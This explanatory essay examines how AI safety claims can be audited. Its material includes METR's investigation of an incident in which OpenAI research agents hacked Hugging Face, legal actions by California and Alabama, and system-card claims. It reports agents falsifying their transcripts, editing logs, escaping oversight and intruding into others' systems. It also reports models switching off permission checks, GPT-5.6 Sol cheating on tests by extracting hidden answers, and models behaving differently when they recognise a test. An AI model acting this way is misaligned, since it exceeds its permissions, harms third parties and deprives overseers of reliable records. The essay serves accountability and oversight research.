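According to The Decoder, METR had recently said that independent investigators in a case of this kind should be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got some of this access. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, so METR could not question it or test whether it would do the same again. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

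OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems afterwards. The agreement covered seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. It did not cover how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, how well its safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. According to Nolan, Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

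Within these limits, OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access. METR had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On its first two visits it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then used a simpler and broader search to supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR writes that the later visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise its report.

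METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Suppose 5% of the messages had come from agents whose transcripts were missing. The chance that a sample of 100 would contain none of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%.

METR concluded from this test that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This easy and effective check for omissions worked because METR had two sets of records to compare. If OpenAI had supplied only the transcripts, METR would have had little way to tell how many were missing.

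The agents themselves were another reason to doubt the records. They had worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and METR found small experiments of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts. It found no sign that they had gone further but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July, some agents had also gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages on the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. An auditor usually has to worry only that people at the company have altered the files, but here the AI systems under investigation could have done so too, without anybody at OpenAI knowing.

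OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models, which METR values at about $400,000. METR needed the models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), far more than three people could read in six days. The computing alone was worth as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate a basic audit would cost. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could work, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

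GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading, and other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of their own behaviour. In one case it failed to explain that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, calling the work a "slop-vestigation". It also notes that the same company made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it.

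The free credits were probably a smaller threat to METR's independence than its need to be invited back. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to weigh how hard they press a company against the risk of losing access. In an unusually frank footnote to its report, METR says that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

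OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let METR quote 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers at least learn from someone other than OpenAI whether the cuts matter.

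METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and did not check its claims. The report's contents page lists a section arguing that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought the filters OpenAI normally uses against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to test this. People who hear that independent experts investigated the incident might easily assume that those experts confirmed such claims.

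METR had no legal power, but it corrected the public's understanding of why the attack happened. This is good evidence that access is valuable, but weaker evidence that voluntary access is enough, because the attack was already famous and OpenAI had a strong interest in showing it was cooperating. OpenAI had no similar reason to invite anyone to look at the wiki before the public knew about it.

### California goes to court

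California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, and no court has ruled on his allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by giving assurances that it tested its models under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew that its assurances were wrong, but it may have believed them if it missed the signs.

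The complaint alleges other intrusions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

The title page cites two laws, one against unfair competition and the other on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a whole community. It does not cite SB 53, possibly because SB 53 mainly covers statements about catastrophic risks, and the state might struggle to show that the testing involved such a risk when it hurt nobody. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state might still be able to use it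 to rely on a breach of another statute, including SB 53.

This route has a cost for the state. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

about what METR's computing was worth. A court might count many more violations, for example one for every misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could be far more expensive, and to change how it tests its models.

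The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these incidents may have been minor, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI's public statement on 28 July had mentioned "a small number of cases" in which models used other people's exposed credentials. That doesn't contradict the larger figure, because the two count different things. But the public did not know the larger figure until the state published it. This is the best example so far of an official inquiry producing a safety disclosure that an AI company had not volunteered.

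Bonta is still not satisfied with what he received. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office says the incidents may be "the tip of the iceberg" and that it can't tell because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Even with a subpoena, the state is looking for insiders who can tell it what to ask for, and the office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

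OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had worked constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out. A company and an investigator could sincerely disagree about whether handing over a count of 80 incidents, but declining to explain most of them, is cooperative or evasive. A judge can settle the matter by comparing the investigator's questions with the company's answers.

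The complaint relies partly on material that OpenAI chose to publish, citing its October report about agents that could disable monitoring and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, as people who value candour over checking powers would predict. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem, so staying silent also carries legal risk. If he wins, developers will have a reason to be open if the main cause was what OpenAI concealed, and a reason to keep quiet if it was what the company admitted.

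### Which version of the page?

Alabama's attorney general is also investigating OpenAI, under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Web pages can change, which is a problem for the other inquiries too, and the attorney general's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* addresses it by specifying dates. It defines the events it covers partly by reference to OpenAI's statement "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", and to Hugging Face's technical account as it stood on 19 August. OpenAI updated its statement again on 26 August, so without a fixed date the two sides could have argued about which text the subpoena referred to.

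In its subpoena, Alabama asks for every earlier version of each document, and for an explanation of who destroyed any document that no longer exists, when and why. It also asks for all records of how and when OpenAI became aware of the attack. With those records, Alabama could work out how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the attack and how much came after. The state also wants the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those names could lead investigators to the best witnesses, but OpenAI would have to draw up the list itself, and some employees might not want to be on it.

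Outsiders who cannot subpoena a developer's records have to keep their own copies of its safety framework to see what has been removed. When Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the frameworks, they found that some commitments had become weaker with no clear explanation. xAI's draft set specific limits on what its models should be able to do, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability.

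## Which claims in an AI safety report can be verified

Most claims in a system card are harder to check than a change to a published framework, and how much harder depends on the kind of claim. Process facts describe what the developer did, such as running a test on a particular model version on a particular date. Measured results are the numbers the tests produced. Judgements, such as "the risk is low", are conclusions people drew from those numbers and whatever else they knew.

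| | Process fact | Measured result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Heron's card | "We ran the pathogen test on the released version on 3 March" | "Heron refused 98% of the requests" | "The risk that Heron helps someone make a pathogen is low" |
| Evidence that would confirm it | Dated logs that identify the model file | The replies and the scoring rule, or a repeat of the test | Nothing confirms it outright, but the assessors' notes and reasons can support it |
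| Who holds the evidence | Larkfield | Larkfield, plus anyone who can test the same version | Larkfield's staff, though outside experts can form their own view |
| A false version | Larkfield tested an earlier version | The replies show 78% | The staff had concluded that the risk was moderate |

### Three sentences from one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, contains all three kinds of claim.

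One claim about process is that, unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, the evaluations "are from the final snapshots" of the model. A snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training. To check this claim, an auditor could compute a digital fingerprint of the file that customers use and compare it with that of the file named in the test logs. Anthropic holds the files and the logs. If the claim were false, the logs would show tests on an earlier snapshot, and the results might be accurate measurements of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

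Testing earlier snapshots can also be the more cautious choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains that many of the company's tests for dangerous abilities used whichever snapshot scored highest. Either practice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the developer followed.

The Opus 4.5 card also contained a false claim about how the model was trained. Anthropic first reported that the only puzzles it had trained the model on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training puzzles. It later corrected the claim because the training data had also included the public test puzzles. According to the correction, the reported scores came from a separate set of puzzles that the model had not trained on. An outsider would have struggled to catch the mistake by questioning the model, but an auditor with the training records could have found it.

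The measured result comes from Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work inside the company. In rare cases the model got round safety filters or faulty permission checks, and in very rare cases it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic writes that this happened in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", a completion being a single response. To check this figure, an auditor would need the number of completions, the cases the monitor flagged and the rule for deciding which of them counted. Anthropic holds all of this, so no outsider can repeat the measurement.

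Suppose Anthropic monitored 10 million completions. The sentence would be true if there were 900 cases and false if there were 3,000. If the monitor flagged 900 but missed as many again, the real rate would be 0.018%, and the sentence would be false although nobody had lied. The choice of unit matters too. If an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task, and 0.005% of completions involve such behaviour, then up to

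200 × 0.005% = 1%

of tasks do. "One task in 100" sounds much worse than "one completion in 20,000".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the same upper limit of 0.01% for similar behaviour. Both statements would be true if one model's rate were 0.001% and the other's 0.009%, so they don't show which model behaves better.

The judgement is about the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. In September Anthropic assessed this "as low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In July it had assessed the risk from Opus 5 as very low. Neither assessment can be confirmed from logs. A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is low, because such a year is 99% likely if the annual risk is 1% and 90% likely if it is 10%.

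An auditor can check whether the assessors reached the published conclusion. If they wrote "moderate" in their notes and a manager changed the word, the card would misstate what the company's own experts thought. She can also check the reasons they gave. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes this easier by dividing the argument into numbered claims. One is that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. An auditor can measure that reliability, and if it is high, the claim loses some of its support.

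Developers also decide how much weight to give each result. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. In July, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign.

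It is reasonable to doubt an easy test only when a model passes it, because passing proves little while failing is evidence of weakness. A sceptic could still complain that Anthropic doubted the test only once the result was bad. An auditor could help settle this by checking whether Anthropic had decided how to interpret a high score before it saw one.

### When a result has several true values

A result can be hard to verify even with every log, because it depends on the scoring rule. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the length of coding task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives models over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon.

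Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
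| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 4/10, or 40%, if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule. The rate is 4/6, or 67%, if the tester excludes the attempts in which the model cheated, and 8/10, or 80%, if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% horizon is therefore below a day under METR's usual rule and above a day under the other two.

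Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, so counting these attempts as failures could understate its ability. Counting them as successes measures what the model can get past the scorer. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR could also apply its usual rule only to cheating that it detected.

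METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluator's judgement can therefore depend on test scores supplied by the developer.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out by playing, without instructions. The organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under an alternative. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the alternative, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations,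 using features that OpenAI had designed.

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting, and published twelve scores in all, the lowest of which was 17.5%. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard set-up. Because other companies' models can all use the standard set-up, the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with them. The 99.9% is more relevant to what Astra can do with OpenAI's features.

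OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure for Astra in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. TNW had made the same comparison itself. Both figures are true, but comparing them makes Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's, when the like-for-like ratio is about 8.

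Before anyone can call a figure accurate, then, the report has to state:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards
- which test it used, and how many questions or tasks the test had
- what tools, reasoning effort and computing budget the model had
- how the developer scored cheating and ambiguous answers
- how many times it ran the test, and whether it reported the best run or the average
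- what it left out, and how uncertain the result is.

Leaving out a condition can mislead readers more than a slightly wrong number. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrected one score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which hardly matters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrected "a 1M token limit" in the description of a test to "an unlimited token budget", which changes how readers should interpret the result.

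A proper account of Heron's pathogen test might be: "On 3 March we sent 400 requests, once each, to the released version with its safeguards on. A person read every reply, and did not count an apology followed by help as a refusal. Heron refused 312 (78%)." If Heron's true rate were 78%, a tester who sent 400 new requests of the same kind would usually get between 74% and 82%. A result of 76% would not suggest that Larkfield had lied, but a result of 60% would need an explanation.

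### Models that notice the test

A result can meet all these conditions and still be a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder for testers to notice.

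Suppose Heron refuses 98% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 78% otherwise. Larkfield would log a 98% refusal rate, and an honest auditor who repeated the test would get the same result. The repeat would miss the 78% rate, even though repeating a test is normally the best way to catch a wrong result.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would help. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need tests as well as these records, because testers can ask directly for the most dangerous things a model can do, which customers may never request.

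Fewer observed problems might even be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. It says traditional pre-release tests can't show whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

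### What each level of audit can confirm

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much she has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take expert prompting to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
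| 2. Moderate (months) | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, incidents and computing use, and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, and long-running or sophisticated concealment |
| 3. High (years) | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
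| 4. Very high (continuous) | Records that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, an auditor could send Heron her own pathogen requests and discover that it refuses about 78% of them. She probably wouldn't learn about the hacking test missing from the card, because Larkfield would have selected most of the documents she saw. At level 2, she could examine a sample of the test logs. If Larkfield ran 50 tests and she picked 10 at random, she would have a 20% chance of picking the hacking test. If she had a complete list of the 50, she could find it by comparing the list with the card.

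METR's June work on Sol looks much like level 1. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also says it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

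In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They suggested early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on significant investment starting soon.

An auditor can also describe the system she examined correctly but still be wrong about the company. Larkfield might show her the public version of Heron while its own engineers use another version with fewer restrictions. It might also relax a safety filter the week after she leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

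Deeper access could make auditors less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also worries that auditors who work beside a company's staff will make friends with them and find it harder to criticise them. An engagement lasting years, as at level 3, makes this more likely. The separate teams at level 4 would help, because another team might contradict one that had grown too friendly.

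### Models that only the developer uses

If Larkfield keeps a model for its own research, no customer or rival can test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should report about models they use to write code, produce training data or test other models. The paper includes publicly released models, because they may have far more freedom inside the company.

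They group the disclosures under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They give priority to four questions: how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models; what safety measures are in place; what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

The last question would be the easiest to verify, because the answer is a number. Suppose Larkfield made 1,000 such changes in a quarter and claims that experts reviewed 90% of them. An auditor could pick 50 at random and look for a reviewer's approval. If the claim is true, she should find about 45 approvals, though an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the change carefully. Comparing the abilities of internal and public models is partly a matter of judgement, and she might need to test both herself.

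Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changes significantly. They point out that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, because a duty triggered by change relies on developers to monitor themselves. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details in private.

They concede that such reports may be hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its models' risks if no one outside can check. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written report could be used against them if someone later found it false. This seems too optimistic, because false statements about an internal model are probably less likely to be exposed than any others in a safety report.

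Outside researchers can check some safety claims when companies agree to it. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

Charnock and colleagues also cite a British financial regulator's rule on reviews by "skilled persons", outside experts who examine a firm and report to the regulator. They use it only as an example of how auditors handle confidential documents, but the regulator can also require a firm to undergo such a review. A similar power over AI developers would address the weakness they concede, because an official who doubted a report on an internal model could send in an expert without waiting for the developer's invitation.

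### Is it too early to verify?

A common objection is that verification is premature, because nobody has agreed on what a rigorous AI audit involves and tests go out of date faster than anyone can write standards. Anthropic's experience supports this. It could easily rule out that a model could do a junior researcher's job if the model's test scores were below certain cutoffs, but by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore also relied on its own judgement and a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully do the job.

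But an auditor could have checked the survey without any agreed standard. She could ask who chose the 18, read their answers, and find out whether anyone else had answered and been left out. Similarly, she needs only the logs and a list of the tests, not a theory of AI risk, to find out whether Larkfield tested the released version of Heron or ran a test that the card doesn't mention. Few people yet have the specialised knowledge to judge a model's dangers, and these checks require less of it.

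Measured results fall in between. METR's three estimates show that experts may not agree on the best rule for scoring cheating, but they could still agree on whether someone had applied a stated rule correctly. An auditor could take Larkfield's rule as given, score the 400 replies herself and compare the totals. The objection is much stronger if she is asked to certify that a risk is "low", because she would have no settled standard for that verdict.

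If the easy checks come first, people may mistake them for the hard ones. Larkfield could pass by accurately describing a useless test. It could also avoid failing by describing its tests more vaguely, unless the law specified which conditions a card must state. An auditor's report should therefore make clear that she confirmed what the company did, not that the model is safe.

Waiting for better standards would also lose evidence. An auditor in 2028 may have much better methods for interpreting Heron's replies, but those methods won't help her if Larkfield deleted the replies in 2026.
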